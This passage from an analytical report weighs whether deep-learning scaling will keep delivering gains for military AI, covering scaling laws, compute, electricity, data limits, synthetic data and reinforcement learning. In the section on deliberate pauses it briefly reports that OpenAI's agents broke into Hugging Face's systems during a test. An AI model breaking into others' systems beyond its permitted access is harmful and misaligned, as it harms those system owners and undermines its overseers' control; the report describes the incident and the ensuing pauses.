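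The formula could fail because it is only an empirical fit. The two estimates of E, the irreducible loss, differ by 0.12, more than the whole gain from the first hundredfold increase in compute, so nobody knows precisely how much reducible loss is left. Extrapolation adds further error. *Skaling* (2026) tested several formulas on a large collection of training runs and found that the errors of Hoffmann's formula were three to four times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. A newer formula did better in most of the tests.

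Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Many developers now train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. The same trade-off applies to any model that has to run on a small chip inside a drone.

### Why the loss follows a power law

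If researchers knew why these curves are so regular, they could better predict when the trend will end. One explanation starts from the geometry of the data. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, such as the angle of the light or the position of an object. Let d be the number of those ways that matter for the task.

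Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a network divides this smaller space into cells and makes a simple approximation in each. If the cells have sides of length s, it takes about s^−d cells to cover the space, and the number of cells grows in proportion to the number of parameters N. With a straight-line approximation in each cell, the error is proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴. Since s is proportional to N^(−1/d), the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

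Halving the side of every cell takes 2^d times as many parameters and cuts the loss to a sixteenth. That means 256 times as many parameters when d = 8, and about 10¹⁵ times as many when d = 50. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to data. As the number of training examples grows, the nearest one to any new case gets closer, and that distance also shrinks as a power of the number of examples, with 1/d in the exponent.

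The theory worked very well in Sharma and Kaplan's artificial experiments, in which one network learned to imitate another and the experimenters chose d. It did much worse on language. The exponent for model size in Kaplan's language models was about 0.076, which implies that d is about 53 if the exponent equals 4/d, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 inside such models. They note that 4/d is strictly a lower limit on the exponent, so the result is consistent with the theory but only weakly supports it.

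On this account, the more slowly the loss falls, the wider the range of model sizes over which the power law should hold, because that range grows exponentially with d. Sharma and Kaplan describe several ways the power law could end. The model may run out of data and begin to memorise its examples, or its loss may approach the limit set by the unpredictability of the data. The data might also have extra, thin dimensions that only very large models can use, in which case the loss would keep falling but more slowly.

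The other explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Inside the model, each token or concept corresponds to a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the model's width. A model a few thousand dimensions wide has to represent more than 50,000 tokens and many more concepts. It does this by superposition, in which the directions overlap, so each concept interferes slightly with others.

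Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this with a toy network that compressed a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstructed them. When they discouraged superposition, the network learned only the most common features. Its loss then followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did too. When they encouraged superposition, the network represented nearly all the features, with some overlap between them. When many features share m dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√m. The loss depends on the overlap squared, so it falls as 1/m. This scaling held for a wide range of feature frequencies.

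Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of real language models, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as m to the power −0.91, close to their prediction of −1. They inferred an exponent of −0.88 from Chinchilla's results. These results match their theory better than language results have matched the data-dimension theory. But they did not solve their toy model rigorously, and they did not study how loss depends on the amount of data.

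Their explanation implies that halving the size-dependent loss requires doubling a model's width. Wider models usually have more layers too, so this takes nearly six times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of scaling "is reaching its limits" because it is inefficient, though still possible. They add that models above 70 billion parameters have grown mainly by adding layers, and that their theory may not apply to that kind of growth. They also think designs that encourage superposition could let small models match larger ones.

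Neither theory predicts a sudden stop or gives a date for one. Both suggest that civilian scaling laws are an unreliable guide to military systems. Bahri and colleagues found that changing the input data, or adding noise to it, strongly affected the exponent, so a curve for internet text is little help in predicting performance on radar returns or infrared video. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), models of molecules had an exponent of about 1 for size and 0.54 for data, and data appeared to be the bottleneck. Data may well be the bottleneck for target recognition too, given the "tiny data" that Richbourg described. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, the rarest features suffered the most interference, which may be another reason networks err in rare situations.

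### The cost of a better image classifier

Thompson, an economist of computing at MIT, argued with Greenewald and other colleagues in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that diminishing returns would make deep learning unaffordable. They start from the statistical result that an estimate's error shrinks at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. A deep network also needs more parameters when it has more data, and training compute is proportional to parameters times data. Four times as many of each takes sixteen times the compute, so compute grows at least with the fourth power of performance.

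"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" reports that compute requirements grow much faster in practice than in theory. It compares error rates with the compute used by models in 1,058 research papers. On ImageNet, a standard test in which a network sorts photographs into categories, compute grew with about the ninth power of performance (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9). A second method, based on the hardware and time that researchers reported, gave a power of about 14.

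The best model at the time had an error rate of 11.5% and cost roughly $1 million to train. Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute and cost about $100 billion, which they did not expect anyone to pay. They concluded that deep learning would have to become far more efficient or give way to other methods.

The headline figure depends heavily on the choice of exponent. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% divides it by 2.3. With an exponent of 14, that takes just over 100,000 times as much compute, which matches the projection. With an exponent of 9, it takes about 1,800 times as much, and the bill falls to around $2 billion. Both exponents come from the same paper. For object detection, which is closer to finding targets in drone video, the estimated exponent was about 50, so doubling the compute would lower the error by little more than 1%.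 It is more likely that compute explained little of the progress in that field than that progress really required so much compute.

Nobody appears to have since tested the projection directly by spending $100 billion on an image classifier. The later rise in accuracy above 90% does not refute Thompson and colleagues, because even by their steeper estimate, an error rate of 10% needed only about seven times the compute.

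Their extrapolation is weakest as a forecast of what deep learning can do, because it assumes that methods won't improve. They estimated that three years of improvement in algorithms was worth about as much as ten times the compute. At that pace, algorithms alone would close a 100,000-fold gap in 15 years, or by about 2035. They warned that the estimate might not hold for the most advanced systems, where better algorithms may need more compute. Chinchilla is one counterexample. It performed much better than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher with the same compute, because Hoffmann's team had divided that compute differently between model size and training data.

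### The wall of Coveney and Succi

In *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), Coveney and Succi, who work on computer simulation in chemistry and physics, make the most direct mathematical case against relying on scale. They compare language models with the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. Cutting the error tenfold with that method takes 100 times the compute, which scientists already consider a heavy demand. For a language model, the same reduction would take 10¹⁰ times the resources with an exponent of 0.1, which they call generous, and 10²⁰ times with Kaplan's exponent for compute, 0.05. They conclude that bringing language models up to scientific standards of reliability is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

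The arithmetic is right, but it treats the whole loss as error. Hoffmann's scaling law includes a term, E, for the unpredictability of language, which Kaplan's power law lacks. If E is between 1.7 and 1.8, a loss of 1.97 can never fall tenfold, because most of it does not come from the model's mistakes. The error of a simulation should instead be compared with the reducible loss, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor.

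When developers divide compute well between model size and data, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β). With the corrected constants this exponent is −0.18, so a tenfold reduction takes about 400,000 times the compute, or about three million times with Hoffmann's original constants. Both figures are about 14 powers of ten smaller than 10²⁰, but they are still large enough to support Coveney and Succi's view that larger models alone will not deliver a tenfold improvement soon.

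Coveney and Succi predict what this report calls a slowdown and a shortfall against scientific standards, so "wall" is a misleading word for their result. They define a wall as the point where more resources make accuracy worse, and they say language models have not reached one. They consider the debate over whether scaling will hit a wall comparatively marginal, because the exponents already make further scaling unsustainable.

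Coveney and Succi also offer a reason for the small exponents. A network learns by turning inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs that do not, and such outputs often have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Estimating a fat-tailed distribution accurately takes many more samples. The ability that lets a network learn would then also expose it to accumulating errors. They do not derive the value of any exponent from this conjecture, whereas Sharma and Kaplan, and Liu and colleagues, made numerical predictions and compared them with real models. Coveney and Succi also concede that common activation functions give some protection against long tails, and that the bad outcome isn't inevitable.

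*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a later paper not written as a reply to them, reports that larger models tend to be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matches how often they are right. This is some evidence against the idea that scale hardly improves how models handle uncertainty. It also matters for Cummings's proposal to accept a fallible model once engineers know when to expect its errors. But a model that is well calibrated on a test set may not remain so when conditions change.

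A different kind of limit may be more serious for military use. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed, because the available information does not fully determine the right answer. More context can remove some of this uncertainty, but not the part that comes from ambiguity in the task itself. If a tank and a wooden decoy looked identical in a blurred image, a model of any size would be unable to tell them apart from that image, but adding radar or a second viewing angle might make it possible. When a plan requires more reliability than such a ceiling allows, better sensors would therefore help more than a larger model, which would not raise the ceiling.

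### From loss to ability

Coveney and Succi themselves call loss a "pseudo-metric", because a slightly wrong prediction of the next word is often harmless. Armed forces need software that finds the vehicle or summarises the report correctly. Loss is only loosely related to performance on these tasks, and either can improve without a matching improvement in the other.

Chinchilla and Gopher show how much a small drop in loss can improve accuracy. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times as much data. Hoffmann's formula gives Chinchilla a loss only 0.03 to 0.05 lower than Gopher's, depending on the constants. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%, so Chinchilla gave about a fifth fewer wrong answers. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of harder tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher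 54.4%.

Tasks with many steps can magnify small gains further. If a model gets each step of a 50-step job right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole job in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes the job in about 60% of attempts. A gradual improvement in single predictions can therefore look like a sudden new ability, which a forecaster who tracks only the loss may fail to predict.

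Lower loss can also fail to improve results. Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher but did worse in four MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. The two models scored the same on a test of everyday physical reasoning, and Chinchilla's unprompted text was no less toxic than Gopher's.

Averaging is one reason for this. In an intelligence summary of 1,000 tokens, a single token might indicate whether a column of vehicles is hostile. If a better model raises the probability of the correct word there from 10% to 99%, the average loss falls by only 0.002. If it instead makes each of the other 999 tokens 1% more probable than before, the loss falls by 0.01, over four times as much, but the commander is no better informed. The psychologist Gary Marcus made the general point in his 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall", which he recalled in Fortune (2025). He thought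 the measures that had scaled missed what mattered. That is a fair criticism of loss, but it doesn't show that the abilities that do matter have stopped improving. The gains on MMLU and BIG-bench are evidence that some of them improved as loss fell.

Liu and colleagues add that two models with the same loss may differ in how well they reason and how much they gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful results. That stage can make a model better at a task without lowering its pre-training loss. So a flat loss curve would not prove that deep learning had stalled.

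## Compute, electricity and training data as limits

Loss keeps falling along the predicted curve only while developers keep adding compute and data. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, and xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025, some 1,600 times as much. Ten more years of growth at that rate would multiply compute almost ten million times, which nobody expects. Forecasters disagree about when growth will slow and whether money, chips, electricity or text will run short first.

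### Epoch's forecast for 2030

The best-known attempt to answer this is Epoch's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), in which Sevilla and colleagues estimated how large a training run electricity, chip production, data and latency would each allow by 2030. Latency is the time signals take to pass through a model's layers and between chips, and it limits how far adding chips can speed up a run. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then, which is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and close to what growth of four times a year would require. Electricity was the tightest constraint, followed by chip production.

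Sevilla and colleagues thought a single site could draw one to five gigawatts (GW) by 2030. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In 2025 Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body funded by utilities, raised the estimate for the largest training runs in 2030 to between 4 and 16 GW. Epoch's ranking of September 2026 put the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 0.95 GW, so construction had nearly reached the low end of the first forecast four years early.

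Developers have also changed how they use compute. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it gained more from reinforcement learning on a smaller model. The size of the largest training run is therefore a less reliable measure of progress than it was in 2024, and a year without a larger run does not necessarily mean that developers have run out of chips or power.

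### Money

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If the trend continued from there, one run would cost about $33 billion in 2031 and $2.6 trillion in 2036. A few companies or a government could pay $33 billion, but $2.6 trillion is nearly a tenth of annual American economic output.

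Training runs are only part of the cost. According to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were on course for more than $720 billion of capital spending in 2026, nearly five times what they spent in 2023. If spending kept growing at that rate, about 70% a year, the four companies would spend about $10 trillion in 2031, a third of America's present annual output. Growth will therefore almost certainly slow before 2031, even if spending keeps rising.

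If spending levelled off, compute would keep growing, but more slowly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the capacity at the end of a year was added during that year. If developers then spent the same amount every year and chips did not improve, capacity would grow by 70% in the first year, 41% in the second and 29% in the third. Better chips would raise these figures somewhat.

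Whether investors will keep paying depends on revenue, and the evidence on that conflicts. Entrepreneur Middle East reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion in 2024 to $65 billion by August 2026. But *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI100 expert panel, in its November report, found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns and concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". Funding is also concentrated, with a single OpenAI round accounting for more than half of the $226 billion that AI companies raised in the first quarter of 2026. If a few large investors changed their minds, progress could slow sharply for reasons unrelated to the technical limits of deep learning.

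### Chips and memory

The AI Index puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in practice, so one chip would contribute about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP over 100 days. Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take roughly 145,000 chips, just under 1% of the stock.

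Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, though, while the stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold. If both trends continued, the largest run would take about 7% of all AI chips after five years and more than half after ten. Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, so they could hardly devote half the world's supply to one model. If the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, which is uncertain, it could therefore support fivefold annual growth in the largest run until about 2031 but not until 2036.

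Chip production depends on very few factories. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, though its US expansion began operating in 2025. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could cut the supply within weeks, during the same war for which the Pentagon wants its drone wingmen. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. In late 2025, SK Hynix and Micron both said they had already sold their 2026 output. A new memory factory takes several years to build, so a shortage can slow growth for a few years, but higher prices eventually bring more supply.

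### Electricity

The table shows what would happen if the largest AI data centre doubled its power every year from 946 MW in September 2026. A large data centre draws power day and night, so its demand can be compared with average US generation. American power stations generate about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year according to the US Energy Information Administration, and this averages about 500 GW.

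| September | Power of the largest site | Share of today's average US generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.95 GW | 0.2% |
| 2028 | 3.8 GW | 0.8% |
| 2031 | 30 GW | 6% |
| 2033 | 121 GW | 24% |
| 2036 | 970 GW | 194% |

Developers might sustain annual doubling until 2031, when a training run would need about 30 GW. That is physically conceivable, since it is about what all the world's AI data centres could draw in 2025, which the AI Index puts at 29.6 GW, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Developers could divide the run among several sites, as Epoch's 2024 study expected, so no single place would have to supply all the power. They cannot sustain the doubling until 2036, because a run would then need almost twice as much electricity as the whole United States now generates, and dividing it among sites would not help.

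Doubling the power used for training every year would not by itself sustain the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute. Epoch estimates that leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, so twice the power gives about 2.8 times the compute. The rest of a fivefold increase has to come from longer runs, less precise arithmetic or more chips. If compute grew by a factor of only 2.8 a year, the scaling formula implies that the reducible loss would halve roughly every four years, instead of every two and a half.

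Electricity will limit the industry as a whole sooner than it limits a single favoured site. If total AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and chips became 40% more efficient, AI data centres would need nearly 390 GW by the end of 2028. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects much less. It estimates, according to Entrepreneur Middle East, that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use roughly 950 in 2030, an increase from 55 to 108 GW on average. A 30 GW site would take more than half of that increase. The IEA's forecast may prove too low, as official forecasts of new technologies often do, but actual use would have to be several times higher for the present growth in AI capacity to last until 2030.

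The main difficulty is less fuel than the years it takes to approve and build grid connections, transformers and transmission lines, while developers release new models every few months. Some developers avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site, but turbine makers also have waiting lists. Countries with spare land, money and gas can move faster, and Entrepreneur Middle East reports that the Gulf states are trying to do so.

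### Local opposition and the votes of November 2026

American voters have become another obstacle to building data centres. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Thornton and Ford's *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* cites an analysis that found at least 45 measures. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 800 people where a large data centre was already under construction.

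At least six localities voted for outright bans on data centres, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The headline overstates the result, because voters elsewhere approved temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use or rules requiring public consent, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Ohio had 20 of the measures, and opponents of data centres won or led in all of them. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, more than three-quarters of voters chose a ban. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

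Many of the new limits cap electrical demand, typically at 25 MW. Colossus 2 draws about 38 times that. A cap this low effectively rules out training frontier models at a site, though developers could still use smaller sites to answer users' questions. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for projects of 20 to 30 MW because their gigawatt sites face delays.

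Local opposition has so far had little effect on the industry's capacity. Tom's Hardware counts more than 300 local bans across the country but only three delayed developments, totalling 2.3 GW, while developers expect 38 GW to come online by 2027. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and developers can go to another county. The votes therefore threaten sites due in 2029 or later more than those due next year. State governments could reduce capacity more. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium on data-centre projects until the state develops more thorough regulation. A September poll by Quinnipiac University found that 72% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community. If several large states restricted construction in response to such opposition, they could slow compute growth before grid constraints did.

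### How much slower growth would delay capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated how such a slowdown would affect AI systems' time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and the quality of algorithms. Researchers need compute for the experiments that improve algorithms, so a compute slowdown also slows algorithmic progress. Since compute and the time horizon have each grown at a steady exponential rate, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional.

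Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months while compute grows fivefold a year. If compute growth fell to about 2.2-fold a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would double every eight months. Over five years, it would grow about 180-fold instead of 33,000-fold. Progress would still be rapid, but a plan that counted on the faster rate would be years late. When Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its compute, they projected that a time horizon of one month at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than simple extrapolation suggested.

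The result depends on an assumption that is hard to test. Compute and algorithms have improved together for years, so the historical record cannot show what happens to one when the other slows. Whitfill and colleagues offer only limited experimental evidence. Their model also assumes that AI systems will not speed up research enough to make up for missing chips. If the model is roughly right, though, a slowdown in construction would be enough for sceptics to expect disappointment in the 2030s, even if the mathematics of scaling holds.

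### Deliberate pauses

In 2026 developers also slowed down on purpose. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

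Pauses of a few weeks hardly matter to a forecast for 2031. Longer pauses might, if companies or governments agreed on them, but they would not show what deep learning can do. They would directly affect the Pentagon, which plans to install the newest commercial models within 30 days of release and so depends on companies releasing them.

### How much text is left

The standard estimate of the data supply, from *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch, 2024), is about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate discounts low-quality text and allows for the benefit of training on the same text more than once. The paper projects that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they train models on more text than the compute-optimal amount, as many now do.

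A quick check gives a similar date. If compute grows fivefold each year, developers who divide it well between parameters and tokens need √5, or about 2.2, times as much text each year. Stanford HAI says leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Starting from 30 trillion, developers would reach 300 trillion in just under three years. Uncertainty about the size of the stock has only a limited effect on the date, because even a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would add only about a year and a half.

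Such forecasts have been pushed back before. In 2022 an earlier version of the same study predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as books and articles, and that training on the same text more than once is more useful than they had thought.

The evidence on repetition comes mainly from Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained about 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They found that up to four passes through the same text lowered the loss almost as much as new text would have. After that, each pass was worth less. They fitted this formula:

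D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of new text that would have had the same effect. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and it was estimated at about 15. With four passes, R is 3 and D′ is about 3.7 times U. With sixteen passes, D′ is about 10.6 times U, and no amount of repetition raises it above about 16 times U. Villalobos and colleagues already included some of this gain in their figure of 300 trillion tokens, so multiplying that figure by 16 would count some of the gain twice.

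Epoch's 2024 scaling study estimated that images, video and recorded speech could bring the supply of training data to the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. The range is wide because nobody knows how much an hour of video would add to what a model can learn from text.

Developers can also get more from the text they have. The AI Index cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly published model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4. Its developers carefully pruned and deduplicated their data, and it performs about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks. A shortage of text therefore limits the size of the largest models more than the capabilities of a model of a given size.

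### Synthetic data and model collapse

Models can also write their own training data. The main objection is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Nature, 2024). They trained a language model on text, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated this for several generations. The text became less varied and eventually turned to nonsense.

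Part of the cause is sampling. Suppose a kind of event makes up one in 10,000 examples, and a model generates 10,000 examples to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the event is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If the event is missing, the successor never learns about it and cannot include it in the data it generates. Rare cases therefore disappear first, while the average output may still look normal.

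Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't throw away their old data. In the simple linear model they analysed, if every generation trains only on its predecessor's output, the error after n generations is n times the original. If synthetic data are added to the real data instead, the original error is multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, a sum that stays below 1.65. Their experiments with language models also found that keeping the old data avoided collapse. Synthetic data therefore need not ruin future models, but avoiding collapse is much easier than replacing new human text.

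The AI Index finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the final model is no better than one trained on real data. Purely synthetic data have worked for small models and narrow tasks such as classification and writing code. Code is well suited to synthetic data because a computer can run each program and discard those that fail. No comparable automatic test exists for an essay or for a commander's judgement about what the enemy will do next.

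### Why military data are scarce in a different way

Within a few years, developers may run out of public internet text on which to train language models. Armed forces have a separate problem that larger commercial data sets do little to solve, because much of the data they need has never existed, is classified or soon goes out of date.

Some events are too rare to provide many training examples. No navy has fought a major fleet battle since 1944, and no air defence has faced a large nuclear attack. Exercises and simulations can supply invented examples, which is the purpose of the Pentagon's Ender's Foundry project. A simulator can reproduce well-understood physics, such as how a radar pulse reflects from a known aircraft, but it can reproduce the enemy's behaviour only as far as its programmers know or guess it. A network trained in the simulator may learn their mistakes.

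Secrecy keeps existing data from the people who could use them. A navy may have thousands of hours of sonar recordings that it cannot show to a commercial laboratory, or even to an ally, without revealing how well its sensors work. Few people have the security clearance needed to label the recordings. Enemies also hide their equipment, which is why Richbourg wrote of "tiny data".

Opponents also make old data less useful by changing what they do. Suppose an army labels 10,000 new images of enemy vehicles a month, and changes in camouflage and equipment halve the value of old images every six months. The army's collection will never be more useful than about 87,000 new images, and it will reach three-quarters of that limit within a year. If the enemy changes twice as fast, the limit falls by half. Civilian data age too, but a photograph of a cat from 2010 is still useful for training a model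 to recognise cats.

Ukraine is the strongest counterexample to the idea that armed forces have only "tiny data". Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of battlefield video from drones since 2022. The video should help a great deal with recognising Russian vehicles from small drones over Ukrainian fields, but much less with finding ships in the Taiwan Strait. Continuous fighting also lets Ukraine replace old data quickly, which an army at peace can't do.

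Pre-training can also reduce the amount of military data that armed forces need. A network that has already learned to recognise edges, wheels and shadows from millions of ordinary photographs may need only hundreds of examples of a new tank, rather than many thousands. That makes military recognition systems cheaper to build than Richbourg implied in 2018. Pre-training helps least where military sensors, such as sonar, have no large civilian counterpart, and where an enemy has designed something to look unlike anything in the data.

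### The AI100 verdict

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report, which Michael Wooldridge of Oxford presented at the Stanford HAI seminar *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), supports the sceptics on scaling. The panel credits scaling with the chief advances of the past five years but finds it "running into data and compute constraints", according to the takeaways reproduced in Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026). Constantin reports that the reasons are a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for frontier models.

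The verdict on data matches Epoch's estimates. The verdict on compute is more debatable, since the four largest spenders were still increasing their budgets rapidly in 2026. Companies may keep buying compute even if it costs more than it is worth to society or to shareholders. The panel does not predict a stall, and its takeaways give no year in which either constraint would stop progress. It says that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five. Wooldridge's seminar also examined why the 2021 panel had underestimated scaling.

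The panel calls military AI a transformative force in active conflicts and does not think it depends on a breakthrough. This is a stronger judgement than the one the Carnegie Endowment reached in August about the American armed forces. The panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Longer reasoning uses chips and electricity every time someone asks a question, so it shifts part of the demand for compute from training to everyday use.

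## Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better algorithms

Since 2024, developers have made much of their progress after pre-training, by rewarding models for correct answers and letting them reason for longer before they reply. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. If these methods can still produce large enough gains, a shortage of electricity or training text need not slow progress much before 2036. But they work best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and many of the tasks armed forces want done can't be checked that way.

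### How a model learns from checked answers

This kind of reinforcement learning needs a stock of problems and a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts each problem several times, choosing its words partly at random so that the attempts differ. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used batches of 48 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each.
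2. A program checks the final answer against the known one or, if the problem asks for code, runs the code on a set of tests. It usually ignores the reasoning that led to the answer.
3. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then subtracts the average reward for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt scores +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
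4. Gradient descent updates the parameters so that the words in attempts with positive scores become more probable and the words in the others less probable. A cap on the size of the change keeps one batch from distorting the model.

If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is about 0.16%. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from a model that already succeeds occasionally, which is why pre-training comes first.

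Reinforcement learning suits some military skills well, such as landing an aircraft or intercepting one, because a flight simulator can score them automatically. It suits target recognition less, because someone has to know what was in the picture. It suits judging an enemy's intentions least, because no automatic test exists.

Developers expanded reinforcement learning quickly because they started from a low base. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model as for pre-training. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold from its o1 reasoning model to its successor, o3. Two tenfold increases from DeepSeek's starting point would bring reinforcement learning to nearly four times the compute used for pre-training. After that, it can grow only about as fast as total training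 compute.

### Curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta or at universities, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring what additional reinforcement learning achieves. Their results fit this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems kept out of training.
- R₀ is that share at the start.
- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning.
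- A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows.
- C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

If B is 1, compute equal to C_mid achieves half the possible gain, ten times as much achieves 91%, and a hundred times as much achieves 99%. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 chip-hours and closely predicted those from the next 50,000.

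Their best method had a ceiling of 0.61 on a model with 8 billion parameters. If the formula holds, further training by that method would never get the model to succeed in more than 61% of its attempts. This is much closer to a hard limit than anything in the pre-training scaling laws, in which the reducible loss keeps shrinking.

But the ceiling applies only to one combination of model, problems and training method. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's last layer more precisely. Many other adjustments made training faster without moving the ceiling. A larger model passed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. When a curve flattens, developers have to change the model, the problems or the training method, and deep learning stalls only if they run out of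 useful changes.

The curves are also less reliable outside the conditions in which researchers fitted them. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that how well such fits predict performance later in training depends on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. A smooth curve for mathematics therefore helps little in predicting how well a model will plan an air campaign.

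### New abilities or more dependable ones

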